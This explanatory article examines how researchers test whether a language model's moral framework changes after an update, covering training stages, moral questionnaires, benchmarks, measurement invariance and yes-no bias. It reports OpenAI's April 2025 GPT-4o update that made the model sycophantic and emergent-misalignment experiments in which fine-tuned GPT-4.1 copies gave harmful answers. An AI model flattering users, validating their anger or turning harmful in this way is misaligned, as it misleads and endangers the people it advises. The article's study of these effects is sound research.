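# Measuring whether a language model's moral framework has changed after an update

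## What would count as a change in a language model's moral framework?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes how probable every possible next token is, and the software around it picks one. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people ask them moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or tell a dying parent the truth. Developers often retrain or replace the models, and the answers to moral questions often shift when they do. Some of those shifts are due to chance. Others come from a new tone or a new way of handling yes-or-no questions. Some may reflect a change in what the model's moral judgments depend on, which is probably what most people mean when they ask whether a model's ethics have changed.

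A verdict is a model's answer to one moral question on one occasion. A moral framework is the relatively stable pattern of considerations and weights that would explain a model's verdicts across many cases, if there is one. Researchers disagree about whether the answers of current models are coherent enough to show such a pattern. An update is any change to the deployed model between two tests.

### How developers train and change a model

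In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that it predicts the next token better. Post-training follows. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with good example answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more likely. In preference optimization, they use pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and make the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's post-training as supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the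 answer.

These stages do not seem to matter equally for the values a model expresses. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained four small open models, saved copies during training and asked them 550 value-laden questions. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change in values, and it did so early. On immigration, one Llama model's share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points when it was trained on a set of real chat logs, with most of the rise in the first tenth of the training. When the same starting model was trained on a different set of examples, its share of neutral answers rose by one point and its share of supportive answers by 15. Preference optimization on a standard dataset changed values less, although one of the three methods tested still raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to preferred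 and rejected answers expressing nearly the same values. When they built pairs that did differ in values, preference optimization could reshape a model's values too.

A company may announce a new release under a new name, or publish dated snapshots under an old one. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) tested snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023 to April 2024 as separate versions. A company can also change the model behind a name without telling anyone. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company had expected the change to be subtle and had not proactively announced it. Someone who asked GPT-4o for moral advice on 23 April and again on 26 April would have consulted two different models under the same name.

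OpenAI's first remedy was a new system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before the user's message. The rollback to the earlier version began a day later and took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a notice from the same week, lists both training techniques and system prompts as ways to steer the model's behaviour. Training changes the model's weights, whereas a system prompt changes only the text from which the model computes each token. That is enough to change its answers, and deleting the prompt restores the old behaviour. A tester who sees only the answers may not be able to tell whether the provider has changed the weights or the prompt.

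A model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, because the software draws each token at random according to the computed probabilities. If a model answers "yes" to a moral question 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, a tester who asks once before an update and once after has a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) of getting different answers, even if the update did nothing. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, report that temperature alone could change the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points in simulated work assignments for AI agents.

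### What a moral framework might look like

Moral philosophy has three well-known candidates for a moral framework. Under consequentialism, an act is right or wrong because of its outcomes, so telling a lie that leaves everyone better off is right. Under deontology, some duties bind even when breaking them would do more good, and truthfulness is a standard example. Under virtue ethics, the right act is what a person of good character would do. Honesty and kindness are both virtues, and it takes skill to see which one a situation calls for.

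Moral Foundations Theory comes from psychology and describes what people in fact care about. It sorts their concerns into a few kinds, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which different people weigh differently. Researchers often use it to test language models, partly because it comes with ready-made questionnaires. Honesty is not a separate category in the theory, so a model's judgments about lying could change with little effect on its results in a test that scores only those five concerns.

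A model's moral framework, if it has one, doesn't have to match any of these. For example, it could follow strict rules on questions about money but weigh outcomes on questions about medicine.

### One white lie and five kinds of change

Developers take positions on small moral questions. Anthropic trains its model Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long statement of the values it intends Claude to have. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes a passage which says that many people think it fine to claim to love a gift they dislike, but that Claude should not tell even white lies of this kind. That passage governs what Claude itself may say. Suppose another developer wants its model to approve of white lies when advising other people. The old model advised against them, so the developer fine-tunes it on a few thousand conversations in which someone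 asks whether they may lie to spare a friend's feelings about a gift, a haircut or a dinner. Each example answer approves, briefly and warmly.

This training can most easily change the model's register, the style in which it writes its answers. For example, a model that used to explain at length why you should own up to denting a neighbour's car might now say so in one friendly line, with no change in its judgment. But a scorer can mistake a change in register for a change in judgment. Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o sort their models' answers into support, neutral and oppose. The chat logs that pushed the Llama model towards neutrality on immigration came from conversations with GPT-3.5, which tends to refuse or reply neutrally. The Llama model may have acquired a middle position on immigration or a habit of not taking a position, and the score would look the same either way.

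An update can also change a model's response habits. Nearly every example answer in the imagined training set amounts to "yes", so a model can fit those examples quite well just by saying yes more often. Reversing the question exposes this habit. A model that has come to approve of the lie should answer "no" to "Would it be wrong to tell her I love the scarf?", whereas a model with a habit of saying yes will answer "yes", contradicting its earlier approval. Models can also respond to how the options are labelled. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers were highly sensitive to changes as slight as renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

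If the model approves of lies about gifts, haircuts and dinners however the question is worded, its verdicts on the trained cases have changed. That is all that matters to a user deciding whether to lie about an ugly scarf, but the change may be limited to the kinds of cases used in training.

To find out, a tester would need the model's verdicts on new cases. For example, a man tells his sister that her clumsy wedding speech went well, a doctor falsely assures a widow that her husband felt no pain, and someone praises a hopeless novel whose author is about to quit her job to write. Approval of the first two lies would suggest that the model has learned something broader than a list of occasions when lying is acceptable. Approval of the third would be harder to interpret. That lie spares the author's feelings but may lead her to give up her salary, so a model that approves of it may have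 learned that comforting lies are fine however much harm they do. The tester would also need to check whether the model has become more lenient about lies told for profit, which nobody trained it to excuse.

Finally, an update could change the considerations that produce the verdicts. Take a toy model that approves of a lie whenever *a* × (hurt avoided) is greater than *b* × (deception involved). Doubling *a* and halving *b* have the same effect on every conflict between kindness and honesty, because only the ratio *a*/*b* matters. But doubling *a* gives kindness more weight, while halving *b* gives honesty less. Only cases that set kindness or honesty against something else can distinguish the two changes. Suppose a coach could spare a weaker player's feelings by giving him an undeserved place in the team, with no lie involved. Doubling *a* could change the verdict on this case, but halving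 *b* could not. If a clerk could lie to get an applicant the flat she is entitled to, with nobody's feelings at stake, halving *b* could change the verdict and doubling *a* could not. In a real model, both weights might also be unchanged, and the update might have introduced a tendency to approve whenever the word "friend" appears.

### Which of these is a change of framework?

Under the definition given at the start, a framework changes when its considerations or their weights change. Verdicts on new cases are evidence of such a change, but a tester has to rule out register and response habits as other explanations. People who define a framework differently will count different things as a change.

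Bhatia and colleagues, for instance, define a model's value on a topic as its average probability of supporting, staying neutral or opposing, taken over many questions on that topic. By that definition, the white-lie model's values have changed if its verdicts on gifts and haircuts have changed, whatever the cause. The definition is sensible for tracking a model through training, but it would not distinguish the two toy updates if every question set kindness against honesty.

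The philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance leads to a more demanding test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to AI, explains the idea with Dennett's example of a chess program. The practical way to predict the program's next move is often to say that it "wants" to protect its queen, which requires no view about what goes on inside it. On this view, a model has a moral framework to the extent that describing it as having one predicts its verdicts. If "kindness now counts double" predicts what the updated model will advise the coach, and the old description does not, the framework has changed and there is no further fact to look for. Someone who thinks of a framework as a mechanism will also want evidence that the computation inside the model responds to hurt and to deception, and that this response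 has changed.

The predictive reading seems good enough for anyone who wants to know whether next month's version will give the widow's doctor different advice. The same review notes that current language models lack moral competence if the term is reserved for agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. One could conclude that no update ever changes a model's ethics, because it has none. That may be right about the word "ethics", but it does not help predict the model's advice.

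Whether a changed verdict shows a changed moral framework can depend on which ethical theory the model followed. Suppose an update gives a model better evidence that people rarely discover white lies and seldom mind when they do. A consequentialist model could now approve of a lie it used to condemn because it predicts a different outcome, even though it weighs outcomes exactly as before. If the old model followed a strict rule against lying, this evidence could not have changed its verdict, so the same reversal would mean that the update had removed the rule or added an exception. A tester can reduce this ambiguity by stating the relevant facts in the question.

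The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how hard it can be to separate these kinds of change in a real update. OpenAI says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Flattery seems like a matter of register, agreeing with whatever the user feels seems like a response habit, and urging someone to act on an impulse is a verdict about what they should do. OpenAI's tests before launch generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but some of them were worried about tone and style.

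### Moral performance and moral competence

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. Its central distinction, between moral performance and moral competence, bears directly on what a before-and-after test can show. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, explained to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news outlet, that moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The contrast goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it. We can usually infer competence from performance in people, since someone who keeps giving good advice probably understands what is at stake. Haas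 and colleagues argue that current tests do not justify that inference for language models.

The main reason is that a model may be imitating its training text, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. That text contains the standard dilemmas and decades of commentary on them, so a model may reproduce a familiar answer and the reasons for it, even if its answer doesn't depend on the features that make it right. White lies make a poor test because advice columns have argued both sides for generations. Haas and colleagues propose writing new questions that no model can have seen, designed so that guessing the expected answer fails. One involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

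*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that familiar material makes models seem more competent than they are. According to *Language Model Moral Competence*, MINT Research's overview of this literature, models generally outperformed non-expert humans on standard ethical vignettes, but several did significantly worse than the humans on new scenarios that buried the morally relevant features among irrelevant details. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Even then, a vignette that mentions only the relevant features would not test whether a model can pick them out.

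Haas and colleagues raise two further difficulties. The first is that moral questions have many dimensions, and competence means responding to the relevant ones. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The second is pluralism, which in May's account means that norms vary across cultures and domains. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* instead describes a model that can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint of its own. If so, an update could change how often each perspective comes up without changing the perspectives themselves, and it is unclear whether that would be a new framework or a new mixture of old ones.

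Suppose a tester gives a model 200 dilemmas before and after an update, and the verdicts all match. The model's moral framework may not have changed. Both versions may also be reproducing stock answers to stock dilemmas, and would disagree on unfamiliar ones. Or the weights given to the considerations may have changed, but none of the 200 cases was close enough to the tipping point for the verdict to change. In the toy model, raising *a*/*b* from 1 to 1.5 flips only those cases in which the deception is between 1 and 1.5 times as large as the hurt avoided, and a list of obvious cases contains none of them.

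Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't settle the matter, because the explanation is another output and open to the same doubt. MINT Research cites work by Samway and colleagues in which models gave more deontological reasons while working towards an answer and more consequentialist ones when explaining it afterwards. Researchers who grade explanations typically check their consistency or rate their quality without testing whether the reasoning supports the decision, according to a survey in *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026), as summarised in *Position* (2026).

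A better comparison is between what the old and new models' verdicts depend on. Haas and colleagues recommend varying each test question along a range of features, some morally relevant and some not. Libert and colleagues use the same idea to measure competence from behaviour alone. Verdicts should stay the same when the relevant features do, and be able to change when those features change. For the white-lie model, one would vary how hurt the friend would be, how much the lie might harm her later, and something irrelevant, such as the day of the week. If the degree of hurt made no difference to the old model's advice but the new model's advice depends closely on it, that is much stronger evidence of a change in considerations than any count of matching answers.

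Even this does not show competence. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, test whether a model's choices between moral wrongs fit any consistent ranking of how bad those wrongs are. They point out that choices that fit no ranking cannot have come from weighing the wrongs on a single scale, but choices that do fit one may still come from a process with no moral content.

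## What do moral questionnaires and benchmarks measure before and after an update?

Researchers usually compare two versions of a model by giving both the same test, either a questionnaire or a benchmark. A questionnaire produces a profile, a set of scores for how strongly the respondent endorses each kind of moral concern, and has no right answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of cases. On most, a model earns points by giving the answers that people have labelled correct, but on some the tester only records which option the model picks.

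### How a questionnaire turns answers into a profile

The psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek designed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) in 2011 to measure how much people care about each concern in Moral Foundations Theory. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) describes the questionnaire's two parts. In one, people rate how relevant various considerations are to deciding whether something is right or wrong. In the other, they rate how much they agree with specific moral statements. Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a 36-statement revision, the MFQ-2, in 2023. It has six foundations because it splits fairness into equality (roughly, everyone getting the same) and proportionality (people getting what they have earned).

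Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, gave the MFQ-2 to several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each prompt contained one statement and told the model to rate how well it described "you or your opinions", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and to reply with only the number. They gave the model each statement ten times. Each foundation has six statements, so its score is the average of 60 ratings.

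The Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015, use short scenes instead of general statements. In each scene, someone violates a single foundation. For example, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year (loyalty), or a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders (authority). The set adds liberty as a foundation, calls purity "sanctity", and includes a few scenes in which someone only breaks a social norm, for instance by refusing to replace an old rotary phone. Respondents rate how wrong each behaviour is from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely).

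Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 vignettes to 21 models from six companies. For most models, Kirgis averaged ten answers to each vignette. For xAI's models and some of OpenAI's, the companies' software also supplies the probabilities of the most likely answers, so Kirgis multiplied each of the three most likely ratings by its probability and added the results. For example, a model that gives 60% to "3", 30% to "4" and 10% to "2" scores 3.2. This method is more precise than averaging ten answers, but the published formula does not rescale the three probabilities when they add up to less than one, so a model that spreads its probability over all five ratings will score slightly too low. A tester comparing two versions should use the same method for both, but this isn't always possible. Kirgis could not get these probabilities for o3-mini,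 a reasoning model from OpenAI, and so had to score it differently from GPT-4.1.

The MFQ measures agreement with moral principles, while the vignettes measure reactions to specific cases. Oliver and colleagues cite a study by Nunes and colleagues in which models' scores on the two instruments did not correlate. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes that result as "moral hypocrisy", a gap between abstract principles and concrete judgments. Oliver and colleagues expect some divergence because the instruments elicit different things. They also cite work by Ji and colleagues in which neither instrument predicted how a model would choose between two moral statements. An update might therefore change a model's MFQ profile without changing its vignette profile, or the reverse. The vignettes are probably the better guide to what advice the new version will give, but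 rating a stranger's curfew violation is still a different task from advising a user.

### How a benchmark scores a verdict

ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, is the best-known early benchmark. People have labeled its short scenarios, for example by whether an act is clearly wrong, and a model's score is the share of its verdicts that match the labels. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, call such labels "putative" ground truth, and a label does seem inappropriate for a question like whether to lie about an ugly scarf.

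Accuracy is also a poor summary of change. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right both before and after an update. Its verdicts may be identical, or it may now get 100 of the old successes wrong and all 100 of the old failures right. In the second case, a fifth of its verdicts have reversed while the score has stayed at 90%. A tester has to keep the individual verdicts to distinguish the two possibilities.

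MoralChoice, from Nino Scherrer and colleagues in 2023, avoids part of this problem. Each scenario offers two actions, and the tester records how often the model picks each one. Some scenarios are easy, while reasonable people disagree about others, such as whether to tell a white lie. The tester can detect a shift on the disputed scenarios without deciding which answer is right. The Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another, work in a similar way. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, each model had to reply "Case 1" or "Case 2" to every scenario. Because the scenarios vary many features at once, such as the number of people and their ages, a researcher can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. These estimates come closer than any accuracy score to measuring how a moral framework weighs different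 considerations, but they cover only one unusual kind of traffic accident.

MORABLES (Marcuzzo et al., 2025), a later benchmark, tests whether a model can choose the moral that fits a fable. A model can do this without endorsing the moral. An update that trained a model to approve of white lies might not change its MORABLES score at all, and an update that only improved how well it reads stories could raise the score by several points without changing its values.

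MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores a model's moral reasoning instead of its verdict. It has 1,000 dilemmas, and for each one professional philosophers listed criteria that a good analysis should meet, such as identifying who is affected. Each of the 500 public dilemmas has 10 to 30 criteria. According to Zhu and Lazar, the model writes an open-ended analysis, a second model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the sum of these results, weighted by the importance the philosophers gave each criterion.

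### GPT-4.1 before, during and after a bad influence

Vaugrante and colleagues used the MFQ-2 to track three sizes of GPT-4.1 through two rounds of training. In the first round, they fine-tuned copies on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. In the second round, they tried to reverse the damage by training on correct answers to the trivia questions or on secure code.

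The reported scores run from −0.5 (strongest endorsement of a foundation) to +0.5 (strongest rejection), with 0 as the midpoint. Subtracting four times a score from three converts it back to the questionnaire's 1-to-5 scale, which gives the following averages for the largest model. The last row shows how harmful each copy was on 320 provocative prompts, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful). GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and only the worst of ten answers to each prompt counted.

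| | Original | After wrong trivia | After correct trivia | After insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Proportionality | 4.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Authority | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Loyalty | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Equality | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Purity | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Harmfulness | 1.3 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

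The spread around these averages varies widely. The original model's standard deviation on care was zero, because it answered 5 every time. On purity, the standard deviation was about one point on the 1-to-5 scale for the original model and nearly one and a half for the insecure-code copy. Some of that spread presumably arises because the six purity statements cover different things, and some because the model gives different answers to the same statement. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that some statements are ambiguous.

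The wrong-trivia copy nearly reversed the original profile, giving low scores to the four foundations that the original model had endorsed and high scores to the two it had rejected. The copy could have turned against care and towards equality, or the 800 wrong answers could have taught it to avoid whatever answer it would otherwise have given, which would turn 5s into low numbers and 2s into high ones. Its harmful replies to open questions show that the change went well beyond its questionnaire answers, but they are hardly evidence of a new commitment to economic equality. The smaller models did not show the reversal. After the same training, GPT-4.1 mini averaged between 2.6 and 2.8 on all six foundations, so its profile was almost flat.

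The average for the insecure-code copy of GPT-4.1 rose by more than a point, and the copy endorsed all six foundations strongly, even as its answers became more harmful. It may have been giving a high number to almost any statement, rather than becoming more devoted to loyalty, equality and purity. A second measure from Vaugrante and colleagues supports this explanation. They asked the models in four formats which pole of each foundation they leaned towards, for instance care or harm, and varied the order or direction of the options. On that measure, the insecure-code copy was close to neutral on all six foundations. They attribute the inconsistency to ambiguous statements in the questionnaire, and also mention that the code-trained models often produced random or irrelevant output. A habit of giving high numbers seems at least as good an explanation.

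### Comparisons between releases

Fine-tuning experiments have the advantage that the researcher knows what changed. With commercial releases, almost everything may have changed at once.

Kirgis found that, on average, models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than a representative sample of Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less bad. The gap was widest for loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave particularly low ratings. Almost every company's larger and more recent models were further from the human average than its smaller and earlier ones, putting less weight on loyalty and authority and more on care, fairness and liberty. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

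This looks like a trend in moral frameworks across releases, but the study can't isolate its cause, because newer models tend to be more capable and also come with new training data and new post-training. Kirgis says the study can't identify what in training produced the differences, but suggests a possible explanation for loyalty. Developers train models directly for honesty, which often conflicts with loyalty. If so, a newer model might excuse the employee who jokes about his company's bad year because he is telling the truth, even though the model's view of loyalty hasn't changed.

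Loyalty also seems hard to measure in models that haven't changed. Oliver and colleagues gave 90 vignettes to six unchanged models, five times each within five hours, and shuffled the order each time. They computed the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when a model's ratings differ between vignettes but hardly at all between repeats of the same vignette. It ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 for sanctity, but only from 0.05 to 0.57 for loyalty. This may be partly because the models rated most loyalty violations as mild, so their ratings differed little between vignettes. Even so, confirming a shift in the loyalty score takes more repeats than confirming one in the sanctity score.

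M. Z. Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations* (2026) traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) lists it among several before-and-after studies of deployed models, and criticises them all for not stating their resolution, meaning the smallest change they could have detected. Another study on the list, by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

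Benchmark scores also drift. *The Moving Target* (2026) covers three successive generations each of the open models Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five benchmarks related to trustworthiness. Each benchmark used three prompt templates, for a total of 36,000 individual decisions. The average change from one generation to the next was well above the paper's estimate of what would appear if nothing had changed. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the change could reflect the models' values or something else about how they answer.

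### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a standard way of stating this problem, because they meet it whenever they compare the questionnaire scores of two countries or two generations. They write the answer to a single item as

x = t + L·f + e

Here *x* is the answer and *f* is the trait the item should measure, such as how much care matters to the respondent. The loading *L* is how many points the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept *t* is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and *e* is random error. Measurement invariance holds when *t* and *L* are the same for both groups, or for both versions of a model. A difference in average scores then reflects a difference in *f*.

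If only *L* stays the same, the average changes by the change in *t* plus *L* times the change in *f*. The tester sees only the total change, so they cannot tell whether *t*, *f* or both changed.

Suppose an update only makes a model more agreeable. Let *L* be 1 for every item, and let the intercept rise from 3.0 to 3.5 while the traits stay the same.

| | Trait *f* (unchanged) | Score before | Score after |
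|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +1.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Fairness | +1.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Authority | +0.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Loyalty | −0.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Purity | −0.4 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Every foundation's score has risen by half a point, and with enough repeats every gain would be statistically significant. The order of the foundations is the same, and the gap between care and loyalty is still 1.3 points, so a model with these priorities would resolve a conflict between the two just as it did before. Because loyalty and purity have crossed the midpoint, a careless reader might wrongly conclude that the new version has come to value them.

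One correction is to subtract the model's overall average from each score. The average rises from 3.36 to 3.86, care stands 0.84 above it both times, and the apparent change disappears. But the correction would also erase a real increase in all five concerns. It also fails near the top of the scale. If care had started at 4.8, it could have risen only to 5.0, and after the subtraction care would seem to have lost 0.24 points of priority. This matters in practice because the original GPT-4.1 already scored 5.0 on care.

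The correction also doesn't help when the loading changes. An update that makes a model answer more emphatically could raise *L* from 1 to 1.5 with the intercept still at 3.0. The care score would rise from 4.2 to 4.8 and the purity score would fall from 2.6 to 2.4. The gap would widen from 1.6 points to 2.4, and it would look as though the model had come to favor care over purity more strongly.

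Better items help more than arithmetic does. A tester can word half of the statements so that agreement counts against the foundation. The extra half point then raises the score on one half and lowers it on the other, so the average doesn't change. Yes-or-no answers have a similar bias. The vignettes provide another check because they include scenes that break only a social norm, such as one about a rotary phone. Kirgis found that most models rated these scenes at about zero. If an update raised their ratings along with those for cheating and disloyalty, the model would probably be giving harsher ratings in general.

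Psychologists can test for invariance by giving the questionnaire to hundreds of people in each group and checking whether the items relate to one another in the same way in both. A model version is more like a single person who answers the same form many times. Its answers vary because of random sampling, while the trait being measured presumably stays constant, so they don't show how answers change when the trait does. Researchers could treat many models as the respondents, or give one model many personas, but the results would then describe that set of models or personas and might not hold for the version a company is about to release.

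Using one model to score another's answers relies on a related assumption, that the judge's biases are the same before and after the update. Kaplan argues that the biases then cancel in the comparison, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. That seems right, but the condition is hard to meet. It fails, for instance, if an update makes the answers warmer and the judge tends to rate warm answers as kinder.

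### Questionnaires written for people

These questionnaires may not measure anything in a language model. GPT-4.1 has no body to keep pure and no country to be loyal to, so it is unclear what it would mean for a statement about either to describe it "extremely well". Oliver and colleagues note that some psychologists doubt that the MFQ satisfies measurement invariance even among people. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites a finding by Abdurahman and colleagues that models' answers vary too little and are not related to other measures as expected.

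Kirgis's results partly support applying moral foundations theory to models. Concerns for loyalty, authority and sanctity go together in people, and they did across the models in the study. Care and fairness also go together in people, but in the models they did not, and care was strongly correlated with authority and sanctity instead. Kirgis suspects that this is because every developer trains against toxic output. If so, a model's "care" score may partly measure how strongly its developer has discouraged offensive language.

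Models' training data also very probably includes the questionnaires and typical human answers to them. Vaugrante and colleagues used the MFQ-2 statements word for word and argue that prior exposure does no harm in their study, because they compare versions of a model rather than interpret any one version's score. This argument is fairly sound for copies of one model that share the same training text, but weaker for a new release, whose training text may include papers about how the previous release scored. Even between copies, fine-tuning could disrupt a model's memory of the expected answers, and the profile would change for that reason alone.

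### Cases with the moral features already marked

Each vignette is designed to violate one foundation, which makes the resulting profile easy to read. But the model never has to pick out what is morally relevant, a task several models did poorly in the study by Kilov and colleagues. Two versions of a model could therefore have identical profiles even if one had become much worse at noticing that a user's question involves a betrayal.

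Single-foundation items also leave out conflicts between values, where the weights in a moral framework matter. If a model rates a disloyal joke at 1 and a cheating student at 3, we still don't know what it will say about a student who could protect a friend by lying about the cheating. Its answer could depend on how much loyalty is at stake, on how it treats lies, or on a rule that no vignette covers. This may be partly why Ji and colleagues found that neither instrument predicted choices between moral statements. Forced choices like those in MoralChoice are better in this respect because the conflict is built in.

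### Verdicts without reasons

A benchmark that scores only verdicts gives the same score to a model that advises against telling a friend a white lie because lying is wrong and to one that does so because the friend will find out. An update could replace the first reason with the second without changing the score. The difference would appear only when a user asked about a lie that nobody could discover. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, like Haas and colleagues, want more than acceptable outputs as evidence of moral competence.

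MoReBench is an attempt to do better. Strong models met only about 60–75% of its philosophers' criteria, which at first seemed to support the sceptics, but Zhu and Lazar think that much of the shortfall lies in the criteria. (Seth Lazar also co-authored the papers by Kilov and by Snoswell.) They had models write criteria for 100 dilemmas, as the philosophers had done, and the lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 84–89% of what the human lists contained. MoReBench's instructions say that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, but 5,043 of the 11,450 human criteria failed that standard, often because they packed several demands into one. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote them, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

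That is decent evidence that the original scores were too low. GPT-5.4 drafted the rewrites and was also among the models scored, but every model gained between 17 and 21 points, so GPT-5.4 got no special advantage. It is less clear whether the new scores show good moral reasoning. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, met slightly more of the rewritten positive criteria than Claude Sonnet 4 did, which suggests that those criteria have become easy to satisfy. Zhu and Lazar say that the method can't test whether a recommendation follows from the analysis, and that a model could do well here and still fail in messier settings where it has to work out for itself what matters.

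Rewriting the criteria narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 11.7 points to 7.6, and when nearly every model does well on a test, the effect of an update is harder to see. The rewrite also moved every score by more than the original gap between models, so a tester who changes the criteria or the judge between two versions could easily mistake the effect of that change for an improvement in the model. And because the criteria mostly concern which considerations an answer raises and how it organises them, a model that weighs kindness against honesty and recommends the white lie could score the same as one that recommends the truth.

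## How much does a moral verdict depend on how the question is put?

Most of the tests described so far ask each question in one fixed form, which makes it easy to mistake a new response habit for a new judgment. To measure the effect of the form, researchers reword the question and record the flip rate, the share of verdicts that reverse. They have varied the answer format, the way the prompt tells the story, and the opinions the prompt attributes to other people.

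### Yes-no bias

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares the moral decisions and advice of language models with those of people, beginning with 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was put, so reversing the question reversed their advice. For example, a model with this tendency would answer "no" if someone who hates a scarf asked whether to say she loves it, and also if she asked whether to admit that she hates it.

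The same thing happened with everyday conflicts taken from Reddit. 404 Media reports that the researchers asked whether someone was in the wrong for doing something and whether they would be in the wrong for not doing it. The average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. The models also had a separate bias, favouring inaction over action more strongly than people do. Both biases lead to a "no" to "Should I step in?", but the bias toward inaction leads to a "yes" to "Should I stay out of it?".

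PsyPost also reports that these biases appeared in the version of a model that developers had tuned as a chatbot, but not in its pretrained version or in Centaur, a model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Post-training therefore seems able to create a yes-no bias, and many updates change post-training.

### One question in two forms

A "no" can come from the model's judgment, from a bias towards the word "no", or from where that word appears in the prompt. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) designed a set of questions to separate these causes. Huang tested ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 established dilemmas, using 23 configurations of model and reasoning setting and 1.35 million calls. In each dilemma, one option harms someone or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Two dilemmas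 about a vet triggered refusals, so the main results use the other 18.

The battery starts with ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. The model rates one course of action, then rates the other in a separate conversation. Huang used two scales (0–10 and 0–100), ran each in both directions, and asked whether the course was acceptable, whether it was right and whether one should take it. With two courses to rate, that makes 24 ways of asking. Huang rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted the average for the rule-keeping course from the average for the other. The difference, θ, is an estimate of the model's stance, meaning its underlying leaning on a dilemma once the different ways of asking have been averaged out. For example, if a model's average rating was 0.8 for the white lie and 0.5 for the truth, θ would be 0.3.

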